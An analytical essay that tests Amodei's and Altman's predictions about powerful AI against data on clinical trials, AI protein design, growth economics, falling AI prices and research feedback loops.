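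Companies test a new drug on people in three phases, then ask a regulator to approve it. The phase sizes and lengths below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates come from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length | Share that succeed |
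|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe on a large scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | | | 91.8% |

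Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, or about one in 15 programmes (a programme is one drug for one disease). The better-known figure of one in ten comes from a 2014 study, though OpenAI was still using it in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Some of the decline is deliberate. Companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak drugs there, and they also abandon drugs that seem unlikely to sell. But success rates in Phases II and III have fallen too. The overall rates are even lower for cancer (4.7%) and neurology (5.3%), two fields where Amodei predicts a great deal of progress.

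The trials in the table add up to between two and seven years, but the whole process takes longer. The median was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) puts it at 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, blames slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. The gaps alone grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*.

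Biohub, a non-profit research institute, says that a single protein binder typically takes three to four years to develop before trials can begin.

### What better candidates would shorten

If a drug takes three and a half years to design and ten to test, eliminating the design time would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing everything in about 16 months, so the trials would have to shrink from ten years to 16 months or less. At the 2025 median, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients at the end of Amodei's ten years. A drug that AI designed in the third year would reach them after that period was over.

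He answers that drugs that plainly work get through trials much faster, and COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for this. *Global Trends in R&D* (2021) reports that they took an average of seven months to go from the first trial to emergency authorisation. The median for vaccines approved in the previous five years was nine years and four months, about 16 times as long.

The vaccines had unusual advantages, though. The virus was spreading so quickly that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. Governments paid for factories before the results came in, and companies overlapped phases that they normally run one after another. With enough money and political will, a promising cancer drug could also get early factories and overlapping phases, but nothing could produce results that quickly for a drug meant to prevent a disease as slow as Alzheimer's.

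Better candidates would also fail less often. Amodei allows for "a few tries" per drug, but at a success rate of 6.7%, it takes 15 tries on average. To bring the average down to three, about 71% of drugs would have to pass each of the three phases, assuming regulators kept approving 92% of those that reached them. Phase II is furthest from that, at 28%. Companies can run many attempts at the same time, so a low success rate mostly costs them money. It adds years when they have to learn from one failure before starting the next attempt, which is more likely with diseases whose cause nobody understands.

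In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), healthcare investor Bijan Salehizadeh says he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with the slowest part, which is opening a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites and enrolling patients there. He was talking about products now in development. The powerful AI that Amodei defines could negotiate with hospitals and follow up on paperwork at every site at once, and a drug with a large effect would need fewer sites, but patients would still have to volunteer, take the drug and wait for results.

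### Objections from the laboratory

Some biologists think the obstacles begin well before clinical trials. McCarty, an editor at Asimov Press, shares much of Amodei's optimism and sets trials aside, but he argues that biologists know too little about cells to make full use of greater intelligence. They often can't predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene without trying it. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, and the rest survived and appeared entirely normal. Even a very intelligent drug designer who can't predict results like these will keep getting unexpected results in Phase II trials.

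Amodei replies that AI will run the experiments that fill these gaps. McCarty accepts that AI would help, but says that experiments must first become faster and cheaper. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. He thinks people will stay closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

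OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tested part of this question in an experiment described in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein, robots mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The cost per gram fell by 40%, from $698 with the best published method to $422, and the yield rose by 27%. The method makes proteins without growing living cells, which is one of the ways McCarty suggests for speeding up biology. But improving a recipe is an easy case for a closed loop like this because the robots can measure success directly and quickly, whereas an experiment on ageing has no such quick measure.

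Data from patients and cells raises a similar problem. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, says much of it is too messy for AI to learn from, and that "we don't even know" whether anyone can clean it up. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor who is far more hopeful, also told Primack and Rychlewski that the field needs regulatory reform and more data. Amodei would expect AI to invent instruments that collect better data. He may well be right, but this extra step before the cures would use up part of his five to ten years.

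Other readers thought Amodei too cautious. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one critic saw no reason why AI should stop at the level of the best humans, and objected that he neglects what much more powerful systems could do. Amodei does expect such systems, but thinks other bottlenecks would limit their effect. In medicine, the disagreement is over whether a sufficiently capable AI could predict a drug's effects on people so well that regulators would accept shorter trials, or none. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But McCarty points out that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function biologists don't know. An AI would therefore need a great deal of new data before it could simulate a person.

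### What AI has achieved at each stage

The most impressive recent results come from the earliest stage of drug development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes two laboratory experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five disease-related targets, using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (a protein's building blocks) and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

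Results varied widely by target. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and TrkA for only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The specialised design program RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes. The two teams ran separate tests, so the gap between 11% and 19% is only a rough guide to which method is better.

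In the second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 70% bound their target, and 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies could still bind. These rates are much higher partly because the models started from proteins that already worked.

Anthropic had reported a higher rate for new binders. Independent laboratories tested 1,320 of Claude's designs against 15 targets, and 354 (27%) bound, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Claude had specialised design software, whereas GPT-6.2 had to work out the shapes itself.

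Either rate is useful to a drug company. Onava's tests produced at least one working binder for every target, and a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. But this all comes before the first animal test. oaoage points out that researchers have yet to check OpenAI's binders for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety. The 11% is the share of designs that bind to a target in the laboratory, so it can't be compared with the 6.7% of programmes that end in an approved medicine.

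AI seems to have improved results in Phase I, the first stage of testing in people. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared programmes at small drug companies that had verifiably used AI with programmes at similar companies that had not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI group passed Phase I, substantially more than in the other group. The two grods did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. The AI group was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

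A plausible reason for this pattern is that most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. A better molecule may be safer and easier for the body to absorb, which helps in Phase I. Phase II also tests whether hitting the target helps patients at all, and a well-designed molecule won't help them if the theory of the disease is wrong. Still, if every drug passed Phase I 75% of the time and did no better afterwards, overall success would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%, or about one programme in nine. The same effort would produce more medicines, though each would take as long as before.

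AI has also chosen targets, with mixed results. Verge Genomics used it to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug never got past an early trial. Insilico Medicine has done better with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to find the drug's target and design its molecule. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks in an early Phase II trial. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlap.

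Only a few treatments that arguably involve AI have gone further. In a Phase III trial by Merck and Moderna, patients received Merck's existing drug Keytruda and a personalised mRNA treatment, with software choosing which features of each patient's tumour to attack. The companies have announced that the trial met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning or spreading. Primack and Rychlewski describe the software's role as making decisions for individual patients rather than developing drugs. Still, the treatment is close to something Amodei hopes for, since he expects AI to make treatments tailored to the genes of a particular cancer much cheaper to produce.

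No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Primack and Rychlewski summarise a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that describes AI's clinical impact so far as "disappointingly limited".

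None of this refutes Amodei, because his period starts only once powerful AI exists, and drugs now in Phase III were first developed with much weaker systems. But his timetable depends on much shorter trials, where AI has so far made the least difference. Roland finds an effect on success rates at small companies, but none on overall speed.

### The "dream scenario" for poor countries

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival. He points to the eradication of smallpox in the 1970s and to inventions that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. He is less confident about incomes, because economies are complex and face many human constraints, including corruption and weak institutions.

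He still offers a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that would come from better economic decisions. Several East Asian countries grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after their planners made a few good choices, such as promoting exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that rate. The other half would come from new technology that spreads by itself, as mobile phones did in Africa, and from healthier workers. He presents this as a goal and says it is "not what happens by default".

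The two halves may overlap. East Asian countries grew quickly largely because they adopted machines and methods that richer countries had already invented. Their 10% therefore already includes some of the benefit of spreading technology, and adding another 10% for it risks counting that benefit twice.

Amodei says that growth of 20% a year would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's current level of roughly $13,000 in five to ten years.

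| Growth | Income per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year per person | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year in total, with population growing 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year per person | $3,200 | $5,200 |

Only the ten-year figure in the first row is close to China's level. Reaching that level in five years would take growth of about 45% a year. Amodei writes of GDP growth, which normally means growth of the whole economy. Sub-Saharan Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so its GDP per person would grow more slowly than its total GDP. If he means total GDP, the region would be about a quarter short of China's level after ten years and would need almost two more years to reach it.

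He adds that the same growth would lift "much of the rest of the developing world" above the current American level, which he puts at about $75,000 a head. To reach that level in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100. China would narrowly reach it. India, starting at roughly $2,700, would reach about $16,700.

### The slowest necessary step

Economists have described a general version of the problem with clinical trials. In the 1960s William Baumol noticed that as factories became more productive, a growing share of spending went to things like teaching and live music, where productivity hardly rose. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If production needs many kinds of work that can't easily replace one another, growth depends on the work that is essential but hard to improve.

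How tightly it depends on that work is a matter of what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Suppose output requires two kinds of work in equal measure, and AI makes the first far more productive while the second stays the same. A standard formula then gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when the first kind is 10 times as productive | Output when it is 1,000 times as productive |
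|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

Growth of 20% a year for ten years multiplies output by 6.2. In the first row, output can never more than double, which over ten years is about 7% a year. With the same low elasticity, output could rise sixfold only if the work that AI can't improve made up no more than 16% of the total at the start. Two people who agree about how clever AI will be can therefore disagree about whether 20% growth is possible, if one expects AI and robots to do almost everything soon and the other expects a fifth of the work to remain.

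In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could make economies grow very fast. Human workers take two decades to raise, but if AI can do their work, an economy can spend its output on more computers and robots, which produce more output in turn. They think growth of 30% a year is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it would be unwarranted.

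Acemoglu (2024) is much more doubtful. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* he multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the likely saving on each task, and concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. His estimate concerns AI roughly like what existed when he wrote, so it doesn't contradict a prediction about powerful AI. Jones and Tonetti come closer to contradicting one in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They model an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks, including research, and find that growth speeds up, but slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest.

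These studies mostly concern rich countries. A poor country can grow faster than a rich one by copying it, but it has to build power stations, roads and factories to do so. As a rough calculation, suppose a country's buildings and machines are worth two and a half years of its output, 5% of them wear out each year, and they must grow in step with the economy. At 10% growth the country must invest about 38% of its income, close to what the fastest-growing East Asian economies managed. At 20% it must invest about 63%, leaving little more than a third for people to live on. Foreign investors could cover part of the cost, and AI might make construction cheaper or help countries produce more with what they have. Amodei mentions better building materials and transport drones, but doesn't discuss how poor countries would pay for the construction.

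Sometimes the slowest step is social. McCarty describes a variety of rice that survives up to two weeks of flooding, whereas ordinary rice dies after about three days. When the seeds first reached South Asia, many farmers couldn't get them because other farmers refused to trade with members of certain castes.

AI may also stop poor countries from growing the way East Asian countries did, by exporting goods made with cheap labour. That labour is worth much less once machines can do the same work in rich countries. Amodei concedes that automation poses a challenge for countries that haven't yet industrialised, and leaves it to economists and policymakers to find them another way to grow.

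## What reasoning stands behind Altman's dates?

Altman writes mainly about the arrival of powerful AI and says little about bottlenecks, whereas Amodei takes its arrival for granted and asks what would slow it down afterwards. Altman argues from two trends that he expects to continue: AI has improved steadily as companies have spent more on it, and using it has become much cheaper. To get a date from these trends, he would have to say how fast they are moving and how far they still have to go. His four dated essays include some information about the speed but none about the remaining distance.

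### "The Intelligence Age": deep learning worked

Altman attributes AI's progress up to September 2024 to deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data. He says that it worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that people put more and more resources into it. He also says that deep learning can learn any distribution of data, or really the rules that produce the data. For example, a network that sees enough English text picks up the patterns behind English. According to Altman, the more data and computing power deep learning gets, the better it becomes at helping people solve hard problems.

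From this he predicts that AI will keep improving with scale and will eventually be good enough to help build its successors and speed up science in general. He admits that many details remain to be worked out, but thinks it would be "a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge", because deep learning works and researchers will solve the remaining problems.

The trend is real and is a good reason to expect better AI, but it doesn't give a date. To get a date from it, Altman would need to say how quickly the resources will grow, how much each increase improves the AI, and how much improvement separates the AI of 2024 from superintelligence. He gives none of these numbers, and nobody could give the last one without a definition of superintelligence. His "few thousand days" is therefore a personal judgement that may be well-informed but that readers can't check.

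Altman's "a few thousand days" sets a very loose limit. 2,000 days from the essay's publication is March 2030, and 5,000 days is June 2038. Siegler points out in *An AI Call to Arms* that anything short of 10,000 days might qualify, which would extend the limit to February 2052. He adds that Altman's "it may take longer" removes even that limit.

If the resources that go into AI grow fourfold every year, they will have grown roughly 2,000-fold after 2,000 days and about 180 million-fold after 5,000 days. This range is therefore wide enough that someone who thinks superintelligence needs 2,000 times the resources of 2024 could agree with Altman, and so could someone who thinks it needs 100 million times the resources of 2024.

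### "Reflections": confidence without an argument

Most of "Reflections" is Altman's memoir of OpenAI's first nine years. Near the end, he claims that the company knows how to build AGI and that AI agents may join the workforce in 2025, but he gives no argument for either claim. At the start, he mentions that OpenAI has moved on to models capable of "complex reasoning", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models may have made him confident, since an agent has to get many steps right in a row, but he doesn't make the connection himself.

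Altman instead offers a track record. He grants that his hopes for superintelligence sound like science fiction but says OpenAI has been in that position before. When it started, few people cared, and most of those who did thought it had no chance. That June, he used the same defence, writing that an accurate description of 2025 would have sounded crazier in 2020 than his predictions for 2030 did at the time.

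OpenAI's founders deserve credit for seeing where AI was heading, but by Altman's own account they were much worse at foreseeing how it would get there. They expected a tipping point but were surprised that it was ChatGPT, and they had no idea that they would have to build a product company or raise so much money. In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2, Altman wrote that "predictions about AI are very difficult to make". Ten years earlier, most people had expected AI to take over physical work first, then office work, and creative work last if at all, but it seemed to be happening in the opposite order.

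Altman has also been wrong about a date outside AI. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion, a nuclear fusion company he chaired, was on pace to produce, by 2024, more energy from a fusion reaction than it put in. Helion missed that date. So even if he is right about where a technology is heading, that is weak evidence that it will arrive in the year he names.

### The mathematics of "Three Observations"

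Altman comes closest to a worked argument in *Three Observations*, where he makes three claims about the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The third is that the value to society of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

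The claim about the logarithm sounds like bad news for investors, since each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Everything then depends on how much each step is worth. Write *R* for resources, *I* for intelligence and *V* for value, and suppose first that value grows exponentially with intelligence:

*I* = *k* ln *R*

*V* = exp(*aI*) = exp(*ak* ln *R*) = *R*^(*ak*)

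Here *k* is how much intelligence a given increase in resources adds, and *a* is how strongly value rises with intelligence. The logarithm and the exponential cancel out, so value is a power of resources.

| *ak* | Value when resources grow 10-fold | Value when resources grow 1,000-fold | Return on each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | Falls |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | Stays the same |
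| 1.5 | 32 times | 31,600 times | Rises |

So even exponential value isn't enough to justify ever larger spending. It pays increasing returns only if *ak* is greater than 1.

"Super-exponential" value removes that condition. Suppose value grows as exp(*bI*²), for some constant *b*. Substituting for *I* gives *V* = *R*^(*bk*² ln *R*). The exponent now rises with *R*, so it eventually passes 1, whatever *b* and *k* are. After that, each further increase in spending returns more than the last. The case for unlimited investment therefore depends entirely on value being super-exponential, and Altman provides no evidence that it is. Even if he is right, returns could start to rise only at a level of spending that no company or country could afford.

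Intelligence has no natural scale, so Altman's claim about the value of "linearly increasing" intelligence means little on its own. His logarithm supplies a scale, on which each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. Together, his two claims imply that value eventually grows faster than any fixed power of spending. One could test this by comparing what AI companies spend with what their products are worth to people, but he cites no such comparison.

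The logarithmic relationship itself has better support. Scaling laws usually describe how well a model predicts text, which is not quite intelligence, but test scores follow a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores rise with the logarithm of the computing power a model uses to answer, at least until they get near the maximum. It also finds that the best models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, roughly half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per test.

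A logarithm also means that progress slows sharply if spending stays level. A company that buys the same amount of computing power each year will have ten times its first year's total after ten years, but it will need another ninety years for the next tenfold increase. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains that steady progress then depends on getting more and more out of the same hardware. Altman's argument therefore relies heavily on his claim about falling prices.

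### How fast does AI get cheaper?

Altman supports his tenfold rule with the price per token, the word or part of a word by which companies charge for AI. He writes that this price fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over about 16 months, that is about 43-fold a year, more than four times the tenfold drop in his rule. Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months, comes to 1.6-fold a year.

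His example doesn't match OpenAI's price list, though. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. In August 2024 OpenAI charged $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, a 12-fold drop for input and a sixfold drop for output. It charged $0.15 and $0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, a 200-fold drop for input and a 100-fold drop for output. Those two drops average 150-fold, so Altman probably meant the mini model.

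The evidence supports the rule better than the example. The venture capital firm a16z had published the same tenfold rule in November 2024. It found that the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, and the price of scoring close to GPT-4 had fallen 62-fold since March 2023. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI reported prices falling at much more varied rates, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task.

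In its later, broader study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, about four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing ever did. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that gave the best value. They attribute about threefold of this to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

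Two other measurements show much smaller price declines. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) uses data from the payments company Ramp to report that the price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from 21,024 advertised prices, adjusted for the models' abilities much as statisticians adjust computer prices, and finds that prices fell only about 40% a year.

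The table converts these figures to yearly rates.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Observations*, the example | Price per token, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 43-fold |
| a16z | Cheapest model at GPT-3's level | 2021 to 2024 | 10-fold |
| a16z | Cheapest model near GPT-4's level | March 2023 to November 2024 | 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
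| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roytburg | Price firms pay per token | March to September 2026 | 2.9-fold |
| Zhu | Advertised prices, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The high figures track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. A customer who always switches to that model gets the full saving, but many don't switch because they want the best model available or have built their software around a particular one. Newer models also tend to use more tokens to answer the same question, so a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. Zhu could not establish from the data that the cost of a completed task had fallen at all.

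Altman's rule is therefore about right for what he says it covers, "a given level of AI". But it is a poor guide to what people actually pay for AI, which may be falling no faster than Moore's law. The decline in prices also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Altman also writes that lower prices "lead to much more use". Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that use did surge as prices fell in 2026, but spending on AI slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told him that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model now does much of the work.

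That weakens the inference from AI's value to continued investment in it. If the price falls tenfold, use has to grow more than tenfold for the seller's revenue to rise. AI could be worth as much to society as Altman believes while the companies that build it collect only a small part of that value. Investors would then have a reason to stop, even if he were right about everything else.

### Ten billion minds by 2035

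Altman doesn't explain why, by 2035, anyone should be able to call on as much intellect as everyone had in 2025, but his price rule may be the reason. If the price of AI falls tenfold every year for ten years, the price of one person's worth of AI in 2025 would buy ten billion people's worth in 2035, more than the world's population of about eight billion. This is an inference from his numbers and may not be how he arrived at the claim.

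If it is, the claim depends heavily on the rate. At 13-fold a year, AI would become about 140 billion times cheaper in ten years, which is more than enough. At 5-fold, Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure, it would become about ten million times cheaper, and each person could call on the equivalent of a large city's population. At Zhu's rate, it would become about 160 times cheaper, and each person could call on the equivalent of a village. The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found also matters. If the price fell 75-fold a year at first, and that rate slowed steadily to 4.7-fold over two years and then held, the total fall would be about 80 million-fold, a hundredth of what Altman's claim requires.

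Energy sets a harder limit. In "The Gentle Singularity" Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts, a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. If AI were as efficient as the brain, one person using the equivalent of eight billion brains for an hour would need about $16 million of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. To bring this down to $16, AI would have to be a million times more efficient than a brain. If everyone did this at once, the world would need eight billion times as much power.

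Altman may mean something looser, such as on-demand access to any kind of expertise, which is much more plausible. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* calls his vision of equal access a "naive dream" in its headline. The arithmetic is a more basic problem, because it applies however fairly people share the technology.

### "The Gentle Singularity": the sequence and the loops

By June 2025 Altman was writing that rapid AI progress had already begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He thinks "the least-likely part of the work" is over, because the insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 were hard to find but will now allow much more progress. "The Intelligence Age" made the same argument, which he now supports with newer models.

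Altman's sequence, from agents in 2025 to new insights in 2026 and physical tasks in 2027, is in a sensible order. A system has to handle known problems before it can be expected to solve new ones, and the order also fits his 2022 remark that AI was mastering mental work before physical work. But he gives no reason why each stage should take a year.

For 2030, Altman predicts only that one person will be able to get much more done than in 2020, and half of that decade had already passed when he wrote. For 2035 he imagines more, such as a breakthrough in materials science one year and fast connections between brains and computers the next. He links the modest 2030 prediction to the extraordinary 2035 one with three feedback loops, in which progress produces the means for more progress.

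Altman considers AI research the most important loop. If AI let researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, progress would "obviously be quite different". As evidence that this has begun, he cites scientists who report being two or three times more productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then have doubled or tripled too. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an AI model's reasonable answer that pay follows contracts and bargaining and lags behind output by years. Still, scientists' own impressions are weak evidence, and saving time on some tasks doesn't double the number of discoveries.

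A loop can also speed up research for only a short time, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. A lasting speedup depends on AI adding research capacity faster than the problems get harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this contest with a fixed number of human researchers and computers. AI has to improve in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power). If AI became more efficient but still couldn't do certain tasks, research would be held up until people did them. If it learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power would have to cover more work.

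Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. If both numbers are above 1, each round of progress speeds up the next and the loop sustains itself. If either is below 1, the loop fades. From recent data he gets 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of his simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest.

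On these figures, the loop Altman relies on is about as likely to slow down as to speed up. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who expect AI to improve itself far beyond human intelligence haven't supported their assumptions about growth. Altman is open to this criticism because he says what would happen if research sped up tenfold but doesn't explain why it would.

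The infrastructure loop is easier to observe. AI creates economic value, the value attracts money for data centres, and the data centres run more powerful AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

So far, though, much of that money has come from investors who expect profits later. Phillips reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell, so providing AI cost more than it earned, and the gap was widening. Because the loop still needs outside money, it isn't yet self-sustaining. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current rate of about $40 billion, it would overtake the world economy's present output in 2032, around Altman's 3,000-day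 mark. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow well before then, unless the economy itself grows enormously.

Altman imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and that these robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. He says this isn't "that far off" but doesn't say how long a robot would take to build another one. If their number doubled every year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. If it doubled every three years, there would be only ten million, fewer than the number of cars the United States buys in a year. The prediction depends on that doubling time and on the first million robots, which have to work without much human help before the loop can start.

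### Does a smooth curve mean a gentle one?

Altman expects this to feel "impressive but manageable", mainly because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He suggests that in 2020, something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded overwhelming, yet the five years were quite ordinary to live through.

Altman is right that no moment on an exponential curve is special, in the sense that something that doubles every year will always be twice as large a year later. But the amount added each year also doubles, and each year's gain is about as large as all the earlier gains put together. People would find that manageable only if their ability to adjust doubled every year too. If a government takes three years to pass and enforce a law, the AI it was written for will be a thousand times cheaper by the time the law takes effect,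 at Altman's own rate of a tenfold price drop each year.

His loops would also make the curve depart from an exponential. When growth itself speeds up growth, it can follow a curve such as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present time and *T* a fixed future date. This curve is smooth until *T*, where it becomes infinite, a point mathematicians call a singularity. In Tadepalli's model, progress also becomes infinite at a finite date whenever the research loop sustains itself. Real progress would run into physical limits first, but the example shows that smooth progress isn't necessarily gentle.

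Altman also takes comfort from how ordinary life still felt in June 2025. He thought superintelligence was close, yet the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Mowshowitz replies that the world becomes strange only once such a thing is actually built. He also doubts that people have got used to existing AI, and thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy and don't know what it can do. If he is right, the calm up to 2025 reflects slow adoption and is little guide to how people would cope once they had to.

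Mowshowitz's deeper disagreement with Altman is about adaptation. Altman writes that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and cites the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replies that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. After earlier inventions, people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI could do the new work too, they would have no such work to move to. He gives the example of chess, where a human and a computer together could briefly beat a computer alone, until the human stopped adding anything.

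Chess also supports Altman to some extent, because people still play it and watch others play. He predicts something similar in other areas, since people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Siegler, who mocks Altman's vague dates, agrees with him that AI won't take all the jobs. But chess isn't much of a model for a whole economy, because only a few players make a living from it.

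In "Reflections" and "Three Observations", Altman makes a better argument than the smooth curve. OpenAI releases its models early and often to give society time to adapt, so that people can find problems while the systems are still fairly weak and fix them before the next release. On this view, change is manageable because each step is small enough to learn from. Experience from 2020 to 2025 supports this, since schools, programmers and regulators all began to adjust to chatbots while the chatbots still made obvious mistakes.

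This can keep working only if people can recover from the mistakes at each step and the steps come slowly enough for them to respond. The research loop threatens the second condition. If AI let OpenAI do ten years of research in a month, as Altman suggests it might, the company could release all that progress at once, which would give people almost no time to adjust, or hold most of it back, in which case they couldn't start adjusting to it.

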